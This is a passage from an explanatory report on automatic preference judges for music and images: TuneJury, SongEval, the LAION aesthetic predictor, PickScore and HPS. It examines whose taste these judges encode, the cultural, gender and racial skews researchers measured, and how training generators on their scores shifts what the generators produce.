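Two members of the TuneJury team also judged 30 of the Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. One agreed with the vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. These counts imply that both disagreed with the vote on eight pairs. The voters may have had different taste from the researchers or voted carelessly. Kim and colleagues warn that 30 pairs are too few to establish how often people agree, so the researchers' average agreement of 67 per cent isn't a reliable ceiling on how often TuneJury could match the votes.

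### Recognising the better generator

A judge can predict many votes without being able to tell a good clip from a bad one by the same generator. In AIME, the clips in each pair came from different sources, and some generators were much more popular than others. Grötschla and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preference votes and obtained scores from 1.18 for Suno v3.5 down to −1.37 for AudioLDM 2 Large. These scores mean that Suno v3.5 should win about 93 per cent of comparisons with AudioLDM 2 Large. It should win only 56 per cent against its predecessor, Suno v3, which scored 0.96.

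The published scores imply that a program that recognised which generator made each clip, and always picked the more popular generator, would be right about 69 per cent of the time, averaged over all 66 pairings of the 12 generators. TuneJury's 67 per cent isn't directly comparable, because its AIME test also includes the questions about descriptions. But the two figures are close enough that TuneJury's accuracy isn't evidence that it can choose between two clips from the same generator.

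TuneJury's average scores ranked the generators in almost the same order as the AIME workers' choices did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

TuneJury did much worse on generators released after its training data ended. On 799 Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, its accuracy fell to 54 per cent, and the accuracy of the judge from Ma and colleagues was only 56 per cent. Four of the eleven generators in those comparisons were new to TuneJury. It seems to have overrated one of them, a version of ACE-Step. When people voted for ACE-Step's opponent, TuneJury still gave ACE-Step the higher score 74 per cent of the time.

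To correct such errors, Kim and colleagues give each generator an adjustment, β, and subtract it from the scores of all that generator's clips. If clip A has score $r_A$ and comes from a generator with adjustment $\beta_A$, and likewise for clip B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big((r_A-\beta_A)-(r_B-\beta_B)\big).$$

If TuneJury scores two clips 1.0 and 0.6, it gives the first a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the first comes from a generator that TuneJury overrates by 0.8, subtracting that 0.8 lowers the chance to 40 per cent. Corrections estimated from about 100 new votes raised accuracy by around five percentage points on other votes from the same two months. They didn't improve accuracy on votes from April, where the uncorrected judge was already right 64 per cent of the time.

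The correction can't help when both clips come from the same generator, because both get the same adjustment. Yet these comparisons matter most in training, where a generator makes several clips and learns from the ones that score highest. In MusicRL's data, both clips always came from the same generator, which may be one reason its reward model was right only 60 per cent of the time.

TuneJury can detect crude faults within a clip. Its scores fell steadily as the researchers added more noise to eight recordings, and the average dropped from −0.10 to −0.74 when they played the recordings backwards. Such faults are much easier to detect than a difference in quality between two competent piano pieces.

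Ma and colleagues tested this kind of choice with human listeners, using their own judge. Two small generators each made ten clips for each of 2,183 requests. The judge picked the best of the first three and the best of all ten, and the listeners compared these picks with each other, with unselected clips and with real recordings. The team conclude that selection improves quality, but choosing from ten clips wasn't always better than choosing from three. The listeners preferred the real recordings to everything the judge selected.

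### Labels from an AI model

Ma and colleagues trained their judge in two stages, the first without human listeners. In that stage, they asked Qwen3-Omni, an AI model that accepts audio, to compare about 130,000 pairs of clips for musicality and for how well each clip followed the request. The order of the clips can influence models like this, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. One clip in each pair won 52 per cent of the musicality comparisons when it came first and 59 per cent when it came second. The researchers discarded pairs with conflicting answers, leaving about 110,000 in the collection they call CMI-Pref-Pseudo.

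This filter removes some random answers and some effects of clip order, but it can't remove a consistent difference between the model's choices and people's. When Qwen3-Omni was asked about the same 500 test pairs twice, it gave the same musicality answer 94 per cent of the time, but it matched the human choice only 60 per cent of the time.

These labels come from Qwen3-Omni, whose answers depend on the recordings, writing and other material that its developer, Alibaba, trained it on. Nobody sampled that material to represent an audience, so the labels don't represent the taste of any group of listeners.

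The second stage used 6,647 judgements from people. The judge's agreement with Qwen3-Omni on musicality choices fell from about 81 per cent after the first stage to 64 per cent after the second, while its accuracy on CMI-Pref rose from 71 to 78 per cent.

To measure what the AI labels contributed, the researchers trained another version on the human judgements alone. It predicted 71.3 per cent of Music Arena votes, against 73.4 per cent for the version trained on both. A version trained without the human judgements predicted only 64 per cent. The AI labels therefore seem to have been useful as initial training, but the much smaller number of human judgements did more to determine the judge's final choices.

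### Agreement and genre in CMI-RewardBench

Ma and colleagues had annotators judge each of the 500 CMI-Pref test pairs again. The new answers matched the originals 75 per cent of the time, both for musicality and for following the request. Some training pairs also had more than one vote, and agreement on those was 72 per cent for musicality and 69 per cent for following the request.

The researchers note that their judge's 78 per cent accuracy is close to this level of agreement and take this as support for the benchmark. But by the calculation used for MusicRL, a perfect judge could match about 85 per cent of individual choices if all the pairs were equally one-sided. Some of the annotators' agreement may also come from the guidelines they all followed, and listeners who simply picked their favourite might agree less.

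The judge also gives higher musicality scores to classical, jazz and pop than to electronic and experimental music. It might be biased against the lower-scoring genres, or the generators might be worse at them. Such a bias would have little effect when the judge chooses between two clips, because both are made for the same request and usually belong to the same genre. The judge's accuracy on these choices was close to average in the lower-scoring genres.

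The handicap matters more when a developer compares clips from different requests. Suppose jazz clips average 1.3 and experimental clips 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each genre, and the developer keeps every clip that scores above 1.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the developer keeps 73 per cent of the jazz clips but only 27 per cent of the experimental ones. This would happen even if fans of each genre liked their clips equally well. Kim and colleagues suggest using TuneJury to filter collections in this way, but they advise basing the threshold on the user's own kind of music.

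### Training generators on the judges

In the small optimisation test described earlier, raising TuneJury's score helped the weaker generator but moved the stronger one away from a reference collection of real music. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues permanently changed FluxAudio-S, a small open generator. They had it make nine clips for each of 100 requests, then trained it on only the 90 clips with the highest TuneJury scores.

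Ninety clips can cover at most 90 of the 100 requests, so at least ten requests contributed nothing to the training. If TuneJury scores some genres lower, as the other judge does, requests for those genres would be dropped first.

The researchers repeated the experiment at three learning rates, which control how strongly each training step changes the generator. At the highest rate, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but the distance from the reference music rose from 1.76 to 2.43. The middle rate produced most of the gain in score, reaching 0.11, while the distance rose less, to 2.04. An automatic measure of how well the clips matched the requests improved slightly at all three rates. When the researchers ran several rounds at the lowest rate, the score fell each round and was below its starting point by the third.

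Kim and colleagues argue that this conflict between score and distance is independent evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference, but it shows only that the two measures differ. A program that rewarded loud clips would also raise its own score while moving the music away from the reference collection. Again, no new listeners judged the clips.

Herremans and Roy describe how DiffRhythm+ (2025), a generator of full-length songs, was trained using DPO with scores from two automatic judges, SongEval and Audiobox Aesthetics. DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected examples, and an automatic judge can supply them without new raters. A developer generates several versions of a song, scores them with the judge, and uses a high-scoring version as the chosen example and a low-scoring one as the rejected example.

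Six of the ten people who wrote the DiffRhythm+ paper had also worked on SongEval, and the original DiffRhythm supplied more of SongEval's songs than any other generator. Including those songs helps, because a judge is usually more accurate on music similar to what it learned from. But SongEval's definitions also become goals for the generator. Its raters gave high marks for memorability to songs that were easy to remember after a single listen, and for structure to songs with clearly recognisable sections. A drifting ambient song could lose points on both scales for qualities its audience wants.

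The two judges measure partly different things. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the four Audiobox scores correlated at 0.39 to 0.65 with the musicians' musicality ratings, while a judge trained on SongEval reached 0.92. A much simpler measure, the range of notes in the singing, reached 0.75. The researchers explain that vocal range is good for detecting whether a song contains singing at all, and the collection deliberately includes some incomplete, off-key and speech-like songs. Some of the SongEval judge's high correlation probably comes from detecting such failures, which is useful but easier than choosing between two good songs.

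Herremans and Roy report that DiffRhythm+ improves greatly on earlier systems, but they list the same two judges among its evaluation tools, so gains in those judges' scores still need checking with listeners.

SongEval has influenced more than this one generator. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) gave competitors its ratings as training data and used its judge as the official baseline. The organisers had other musically trained experts rate the test songs and included six generators that SongEval doesn't cover, so the challenge better tests whether a judge works on songs from outside its own collection. But the raters were still all people with formal musical backgrounds. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) used SongEval alongside a private collection of 1,569 Chinese songs, mostly made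 by people and rated by just four music experts.

### Is the taste Western?

Herremans and Roy say that current music systems mainly reflect Western traditions, but they don't measure this. SongEval partly contradicts them, because 46 per cent of its songs are in Chinese, though a Mandarin rock song doesn't necessarily take a different approach to melody or harmony. SongEval's developers asked ChatGPT for lyrics and song descriptions in nine genres: blues, pop, rock, classical, jazz, electronic, hip-hop, country and "world music". The last had to cover everything else and accounts for under 10 per cent of the songs.

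Ma and colleagues found that their judge is better at deciding whether music follows a request when the request is in English than when it is in a language with little training data. But a judge could misunderstand a request in Yoruba and still choose the clip that Yoruba-speaking listeners would prefer.

The best-known evidence that musical taste varies between cultures comes from an experiment on single chords. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), McDermott, Schultz and colleagues asked listeners, including Americans and Tsimane', to rate how pleasant various sounds were. The Tsimane' are an Amazonian society in Bolivia with little exposure to Western music. Americans clearly preferred consonant chords, which Western listeners usually hear as smooth and stable, to dissonant ones, but the Tsimane' found both equally pleasant.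 The Tsimane' could tell sounds apart much as Americans could and shared their dislike of harsh, rough sounds, so a general difficulty with the task doesn't explain the result.

Raters who grew up with Western harmony may therefore teach a judge a preference that some other people don't have. In the same experiment, however, people in Bolivian towns and cities, who had heard more Western music, did prefer consonant chords, though less strongly than Americans. Most people who use a music generator have probably heard a great deal of Western pop, so the problem shouldn't be exaggerated. Their tastes may still differ from those of AIME's workers in rhythm, singing style or instruments, which an experiment on chords can't measure.

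AIME's pairs would make a good direct test because the clips and original answers are public. Researchers could play a few hundred pairs to listeners in Lagos, Jakarta and La Paz, ask which clip they prefer, and compare TuneJury's accuracy in each city with its accuracy on the original workers' choices. They would also need to include local music, since a judge could do well on rock and techno in all three cities and still fail on music that AIME's generators never made.

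## The LAION aesthetic predictor: whose idea of a beautiful image

A widely used model for scoring images appeared about three years before the equivalent models for music. In August 2022, LAION, a non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, announced a small model that predicts how much people will like an image. LAION used the model's scores to select the better-looking images from a huge web collection. The team behind Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, then trained the generator's first version on part of that selection. The taste of the people whose ratings trained LAION's model therefore influenced which pictures Stable Diffusion learned to imitate.

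### A score without a comparison

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded LAION in 2021, built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as predicting people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

The predictor works from a summary of the image. CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and text in a common format, turns the image into a long list of numbers, $c_1$ to $c_n$. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

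$$s = b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n.$$

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the scores come as close as possible to the average ratings people gave. Schuhmann also tried more complicated networks, and some had slightly lower errors. He chose the simple version because he thought its rankings looked best.

Unlike a pairwise reward model, the predictor learns from ratings of single images and doesn't take the prompt as input, so a good photograph of a dog gets the same score whether someone asked for a dog or a cathedral. Each score is meant to be readable on its own as a point on the raters' scale, so a developer can choose a cut-off and apply it to billions of unrelated images. But ratings depend on how strict or generous each rater is, a problem that comparisons avoid.

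This kind of training also produces few extreme scores, because a guess near the average is the safest one when the evidence is unclear. *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023) compared the predictor's scores with crowdworkers' ratings of 20 pictures of buildings. The predictor's scores all fell between 4.4 and 6.2, while the workers' average ratings were more spread out. The scores accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in those averages, though this estimate is rough because there were so few pictures.

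### From filter to measure of quality

LAION-5B lists 5.86 billion images from the web, 2.37 billion of them with English captions. Schuhmann scored the English-captioned images and published subsets with different minimum scores. About 600 million images, one in four, scored at least 5, and Stable Diffusion's developers used these. Only 625,000, or one in 3,800, reached 6.5.

A cut-off score is meaningful only for the version of the predictor it was set for. The first version, trained on 5,000 ratings, scored 8 million images above 8, according to LAION's page about that release.

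Other developers have since used the predictor to choose training images and to evaluate finished generators. One research group measured "generation aesthetics" as the percentage of a generator's images that scored above 6.5. IQA-PyTorch, a software library of image-quality measures, includes the predictor as *pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the predictor has influenced the newest commercial generators, because developers now disclose little about their training data.

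### Which images scored above 6.5

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor on LAION's selection and two art collections. They focused on the 6.5 cut-off because researchers often treat images scoring above it as high quality.

The first art collection was 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and 11 of the museum's 19 departments had none of these. Five departments (European Paintings, Photographs, Asian Art, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints) accounted for 45 per cent of the images but 97 per cent of those scoring 6 or more.

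| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8%) | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 (0.01%) | 0 |
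| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

The 177 images were mostly landscapes and portraits by Western or Japanese artists. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. The printmakers Hokusai, with 32, and Hiroshige, with 23, had the most images above the cutoff.

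The second collection, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, has 81,444 works, mainly by Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. None of its 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39 per cent of the collection but 73 per cent of the works that scored above 6.5. Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, had 208 of his 214 works above 6.5, and Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes, had 168 of 170. Pablo Picasso had one of 762, and Salvador Dalí and Andy Warhol had none.

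Cortès and Blanchard have so many high-scoring paintings that they distort the figures for cityscapes. If WikiArt classes nearly all their works as cityscapes, they painted about 70 per cent of the cityscapes that scored above 6.5, and only about 4 per cent of other painters' cityscapes scored that high, the same share as for landscapes. The predictor may therefore give unusually high scores to something these two painters have in common rather than to city views in general.

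A high cut-off also turns a modest difference in typical scores into an extreme difference in the share of images that pass, as with the jazz and experimental clips discussed earlier. The median WikiArt portrait scores 5.90 and the median Picasso 5.51, but 5 per cent of portraits reach 6.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of Picassos.

Most of the Picassos, Dalís and Warhols would have passed the cut-off of 5 used for Stable Diffusion. More than half the images in 15 of the museum's 19 departments would have failed, but so did three-quarters of LAION's English-captioned images. About half of those web images scored at least 4.5, which puts their median slightly below that of the African, American and Oceanian department. The predictor therefore didn't rate this department's art below ordinary web pictures. The department's disadvantage appears at the high cut-offs, which none of its images passed.

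For LAION's own selection, Taylor and colleagues analysed captions. They compared the 6.5 subset with the full selection of 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5, using

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log\frac{\text{share of captions with the word, above 6.5}}{\text{share of captions with the word, in the full selection}}.$$

A positive pointwise mutual information (PMI) value means a word is more common in the captions of high-scoring images than in the selection as a whole. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of the identity terms tested, and appeared in 15,706 captions of images scoring above 6.5. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions above that score, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were under-represented.

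### Photographers and AI enthusiasts

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's three training collections through public documents to find out whose ratings it had learned. They found the smallest through an unlisted YouTube video that Schuhmann had posted in LAION's chat group.

| Collection | Images rated | Average ratings per image | Raters | What the ratings measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
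| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | members of DPChallenge, a photography contest site | quality of a contest entry, 1–10 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts | "How aesthetic do you find this image?" |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts | aesthetic rating, 1–10 |

*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) describes the DPChallenge voters as amateur and professional photographers "with a practiced eye". The published data don't include the voters' nationalities. Taylor and colleagues infer that most were Western because the site was in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. John David Pressman, who made the Simulacra collection, assumed that his raters lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and warned that their taste would probably lean towards fantasy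 and the "nerdy, esoteric".

Fifty people gave 87 per cent of the Simulacra ratings. Schuhmann included each collection once in the training data, so an image apparently counted equally whether 200 people had rated it or one. If so, one Simulacra rating had about 175 times the influence of one contest vote, and those 50 people supplied roughly 30 per cent of the training examples.

The predictor also learned from answers to different questions. In a small test using only images of buildings, Offerman found no significant difference between asking people how much they liked an image and asking how aesthetic they found it. The question behind the contest votes differs more, because DPChallenge members judged each photograph as an entry on a set theme, such as "Skyscape". Murray and colleagues found more disagreement in themed contests than in those open to any subject, and suggest that voters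 disagreed about how well entries fitted the theme. The predictor's training data included these votes but not the themes.

The themes also affected the scores. Contests called "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" had average votes of about 4.8, among the lowest on the site. A predictor trained on those votes could learn to score a picture lower for being bleak, even if it portrayed despair very well.

Averaging the votes also hides how much voters disagreed. Photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional in style or subject. One entry for the theme "Faceless", which many voters found funny and others may have found rude, averaged 5.46, near the middle of the scale. The predictor would have been trained on nearly the same score for a dull photograph that everyone rated 5 or 6.

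### Do the scores reveal the raters' taste?

Taylor and colleagues link the skewed scores to the narrow group of raters. They argue that the predictor reproduces the preference in Western art history for Western work, realism, and pictures of women made for male viewers. In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna (2023) had already objected that a "very select group" sets the standard for image generators, and called for ratings from the Global South and from people who don't use computers.

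The raters were a narrow group, but the predictor can also give low scores to things they never judged. Contest photographers rarely rated a Yoruba carving or a Greek vase, so the predictor mostly extrapolates a vase's score from photographs of other things.

The museum results fit a simpler explanation, that the predictor gives low scores to photographs of solid objects. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. A larger share of images scored 6 or higher in Islamic art than in European sculpture and decorative arts. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median of any department. Taylor and colleagues accept that the difference between flat pictures and objects may partly explain the results.

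It can't be the whole reason, though, because the museum also has Chinese and Indian paintings, and none of them reached 6.5. The Japanese prints that reached 6.5 were largely landscapes. A fairer test would compare works of the same kind from different cultures, such as Persian and Italian ceramics, or Chinese and Dutch landscapes.

CLIP could also be responsible. If it gives nearly the same numbers to a masterpiece and a souvenir mask, no choice of weights can separate them. Researchers could check this by training a new predictor on the same CLIP numbers with ratings from people who know and love African sculpture. If the new predictor ranked sculptures in the order those people preferred, the original ratings would be a more likely cause than CLIP.

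The low scores for abstract art are easier to trace to the raters, because "abstract" is one of the most common subject labels in AVA, and anyone can compare the contest votes for abstract photographs with those for landscapes. If voters marked the abstract ones down, the predictor probably learned to do so from them. Dalí's scores are harder to explain. Raters with a taste for fantasy and the esoteric might be expected to like his melting clocks, but none of his 479 works reached 6.5. The contest photographers' votes may have outweighed theirs, or Pressman may have misjudged his raters' taste.

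Captions are weaker evidence than the art scores because they don't reliably describe who is in a picture. Captions mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to be above the line than those mentioning Europeans or Caucasians. Taylor and colleagues point out that this may be because people often don't mention that somebody is white. People may also not mention that somebody is a man in jobs or settings where they expect to see one. Some words also have other meanings, and many of the 9,617 captions above the line that contain "white" probably use it to describe a colour.

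The kind of website may also matter. Shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts supply much of the full selection, while sites where artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are more prominent among images scoring above 6.5. A portrait on an art site might be titled "Woman in red" but could score highly because of its lighting and composition rather than the woman. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have people label the images directly, then compare men and women in similar kinds of picture.

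WikiArt also provides some evidence against the idea that the predictor rewards pictures made to please men. Only three of its 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits, though many of the nudes may be modernist works that scored low because of their style. The contest site gives some support to the concern about male viewers. Of the five AVA contests with the most votes per image, four were for nudes or lingerie, but vote counts reflect what attracted voters and not how highly they rated it.

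Taylor and colleagues go further and write that LAION's founder designed the predictor to suit his own taste. He chose among models by eye, much as MusicRL's developers listened to clips when deciding how long to train. But those models were all trained on other people's ratings, so he could only choose between versions of those people's taste.

### Several descriptive measures or one filter

Instead of a better universal score, Taylor and colleagues propose that developers measure describable properties, such as photorealism or closeness to a particular visual tradition, and say openly which ones they are aiming for. AVA already has labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. With such measurements, an artist who dislikes photorealism could look for a generator that scores low on it. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will welcome the proposal, because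 a company that wants to claim to have the best generator gains little by admitting that different ones suit different purposes.

Raising the scores of neglected groups wouldn't solve everything either, because a high score can be a disadvantage to the people who made or appear in a picture. The images above 6.5 include many by independent artists and photographers who never agreed to supply training data, and some of them have lost work to image generators. Taylor and colleagues also worry that selecting more pictures of women could make it easier to produce sexual images of them without consent.

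Taylor and colleagues suggest that the LAION predictor really measures photorealism, but their own results don't fit that description very well. European paintings scored 6 or higher more than twice as often as the museum's photographs did, and Impressionist paintings scored about as well as Realist ones. The museum's photographs may be old and faded, but a measure of photorealism should still not rate Hokusai above most of them. "Recognisable scenes in a pleasing style" might be a more accurate description, though "pleasing" again raises the question of whom they please.

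A single filter can be reasonable for removing bad images. Nobody can look through 2.37 billion images, and many are blurred, broken or mostly advertising text. In *simulacra-aesthetic-models*, the programmer crowsonkb recommends similar predictors for removing "obviously poor quality images" before training. People with very different tastes would probably agree about many of those, but they are much less likely to agree about which one image in 3,800 is the most beautiful. This makes the same score harder to defend as a test of finished pictures.

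For developers who need a measure of taste, Indiana University researchers recommend collecting new labels from the intended users, on the kind of images they will see, instead of relying on standard aesthetic benchmarks. Doing this for several groups would take little extra computing. Most of the computing goes into turning images into CLIP's numbers, which every group's predictor could share, and each group would need only its own set of weights. Each predictor may also need relatively few ratings. Schuhmann trained his first on just 5,000 and found it encouraging enough to publish a selection of 120 million images made with it.

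## What image and video generators become when trained on preference scores

In 2023, the year after the LAION predictor appeared, research groups released three pairwise reward models for images: ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS). Developers have since used such models to train image and video generators, pick the best of several outputs and compare finished systems. Researchers have found that the scores depend on the race, gender, attractiveness and mood of the people in the pictures, as well as on image quality.

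### Who chose the pictures

| Reward model | Comparisons | Raters | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | about 137,000 | annotators | score each image for its match with the request, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the images |
| PickScore | over 500,000 | anonymous users of a web app, who typed their own requests | "Click the image you personally prefer" |
| HPSv2 | about 800,000 | annotators | rank the images by quality, match with the request and personal appeal |

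*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) reports that HPSv2's annotators had to put image quality ahead of how well the image matched the request. The users whose votes trained PickScore were anonymous, so nobody can compare their backgrounds with those of the people who use image generators now.

More is public about the annotators for HPSv3, a 2025 successor. According to its developers' figures, reported by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, about 89 per cent of the annotators were aged 18 to 40, and each had to agree with professional artists at least 80 per cent of the time to take part. The developers then kept only the pairs on which they were more than 95 per cent confident that annotators agreed. This makes the training data more consistent, but Guo and colleagues point out that unusual tastes would show up mainly in the disagreements that the filter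 removes.

By 2026, preference training of some kind was common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of 18 image generators that anyone can download, all from the August 2026 leaderboard of LMArena, a public arena. Ten had preference training, three didn't, and the documentation didn't settle the question for the other five. The count includes every kind of preference training, so it doesn't show how many of the ten used PickScore or HPS.

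### Raters, pictures or encoder

A reward model that gives higher scores to pictures of women may have learned this from raters who preferred women, but it can also learn it from raters who don't care about gender, if the pictures differ in some other way. Suppose the raters care only about sharpness, and 80 per cent of the pictures of women are sharp, compared with 50 per cent of the pictures of men. In random pairs of one woman and one man, only the woman's picture is sharp 40 per cent of the time, and only the man's 10 per cent. If raters choose at random in the remaining pairs, the pictures of women win 65 per cent of all pairs.

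The third possible source is the encoder, the existing network on which the reward model is built. PickScore and HPSv2, like the LAION predictor, started from CLIP. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web and may already associate the word "doctor" with one kind of person. Researchers can check this by scoring the same pictures with the original CLIP. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the pictures, they need pairs of equally good pictures, or the same pictures with different votes.

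### More sexual images and more White people

Abdel Magid and colleagues pushed images towards higher scores by adjusting the starting noise, as the TuneJury team did with music clips. Write G(ε, p) for the picture that a generator makes from noise ε and a written request p. The method, called ReNO, searches for the noise that gives the highest score R:

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\; R\big(G(\varepsilon,p),\,p\big).$$

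The method starts from ordinary noise and changes it in 100 small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. An extra term keeps the noise close to the ordinary kind. The generator stays the same, so the results show the direction in which a score pushes the output, but not how far training would change a generator.

The first test used three fast generators to make full-body photos of men and women, many of them doing everyday activities such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier labeled whether each picture was "not safe for work" (NSFW). PickScore had the largest effect, raising the NSFW rate on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

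This doesn't show that PickScore's raters preferred sexual pictures in general. They typed their own requests, and the collection contained sexual material, including child sexual abuse images found by an earlier audit. If someone asks for a nude and picks the more revealing of two pictures, the vote may reflect only the request, but a reward model could still learn to score bare skin higher. Retraining PickScore without the sexual requests would help test this explanation.

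In the second test, the prompt named only an occupation, such as a doctor working in a hospital. The researchers first searched for noise that made the generator draw a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman, and then optimised the image for a higher preference score. They classified the people in the resulting images by comparing them with photographs of volunteers who had stated their own race and gender. Optimising for HPS turned 89 per cent of the non-White subjects White, and optimising for ImageReward turned 76 per cent of them White, while White subjects nearly always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39 per cent of the women into men.

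CLIP, which had no preference training, turned 36 per cent of the non-White subjects White. The encoder could therefore explain part of the drift under HPS, but probably not all of it. The comparison is rough because the search weighted each score differently and may have optimised some more strongly than others.

The generators may also contribute. If a generator usually draws a White doctor, noise chosen to produce a non-White doctor may be easy to disturb, and almost any change might bring back a White one. But when the researchers ran the search in reverse, to lower the score, non-White subjects stayed non-White, which is hard to explain if any change would have the same effect.

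HPS and ImageReward also favoured White people when scoring finished pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues gave them sets of similar images that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. Both models ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the request described someone as dishonest. The researchers list the raters, the pictures and the model's design as possible causes, but their experiments can't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the pictures they saw.

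### Following a skew from the votes to the video

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, examined the votes, the reward models and then a video generator trained on those models. They began with pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, doing the same everyday activity. The picture of the man won more often for 18 of 26 activities in the HPSv2 collection, while the picture of the woman won more often for 11 of 18 in PickScore's collection.

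Every pair included both options, so these results don't depend on how many men and women the collections contained, but the generators may have drawn one gender better than the other. The counts are also weak evidence by themselves. If a coin toss decided each activity, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would happen about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about one time in 13.

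To test the reward models, the researchers generated new pictures of men and women doing the same things and compared the pictures' scores. They then trained copies of one video generator, each on a different reward model, and counted the men and women in videos made from prompts that named an ethnic group but not a gender.

| Model | Score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos after training on it |
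|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before preference training | −0.07 | not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Before this training, 90 per cent of the people in the videos were men. HPSv2.0 started from CLIP, which slightly favoured women, so its preference for men must have come from preference training. The votes in its collection also favour men. HPSv2.1's preferences can't be traced this way because its developers haven't released its training data.

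HPSv2.1 and PickScore favoured women only slightly more than CLIP did, yet training generators on them greatly reduced the share of men. So the score gap doesn't predict the size of the change very well, perhaps because the scores also reward something correlated with gender.

The evidence on ethnicity is less consistent. White people appeared in about 43 per cent of the winning pictures in the HPSv2 collection and 40 per cent of those in PickScore's. Cai and colleagues treat this as a preference, but the figures also depend on how many of the people shown to raters were White. If that share was 43 per cent in HPSv2, its raters showed no preference. In the test with new pictures, the three reward models scored White people slightly lower, relative to other groups, than CLIP did.

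This seems to conflict with the drift towards White people under ReNO. But the two experiments used different pictures and measured different things, and Abdel Magid's team started from noise they had chosen to produce non-White people. The drift may therefore depend on both the generator and the score.

The video generator produced mostly White people when asked only for "a person". The published figures seem to compare each group's share with an even split among only the groups that appeared. On that reading, White people made up 89 per cent of the subjects before training, 87 per cent after training on HPSv2.0, 93 per cent after HPSv2.1 and 88 per cent after PickScore. The original generator produced people from four of the seven ethnic groups in the study, but after training on either version of HPS it produced only White and Middle Eastern people.

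Training also made people's appearance more consistent within each video. After training with HPSv2.0, a person's apparent gender stayed the same in every sampled frame in 98.3 per cent of videos, up from 88.5 per cent. This is a technical improvement, but it also makes a skewed set of videos more convincing.

The study's best evidence about the votes comes from reversing them. Cai and colleagues built two more reward models from the same encoder and nearly 3 million pairs of generated pictures. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. The man always won in the votes used for the first model, and the woman always won in those used for the second. Men made up 98 per cent of the people in the videos after training with the first model and 65 per cent after training with the second. Since the pictures and encoder were the same, the difference must come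 from the votes. The researchers assigned these votes themselves, so the experiment shows the effect one-sided choices can have but doesn't measure how one-sided real raters are.

The version in which women always won can also correct a generator that draws too many men. The researchers chose it over a neutral version because they expected neutral scores to leave the existing imbalance in place. But it is unfair by design, and would worsen the imbalance in a generator that already draws mostly women. Someone also has to decide what the right balance is, and Cai and colleagues warn that people could use the same method to exclude a group deliberately. Developers would need viewers to compare videos made before and after the correction to find out whether it reduces quality.

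### Attractive faces

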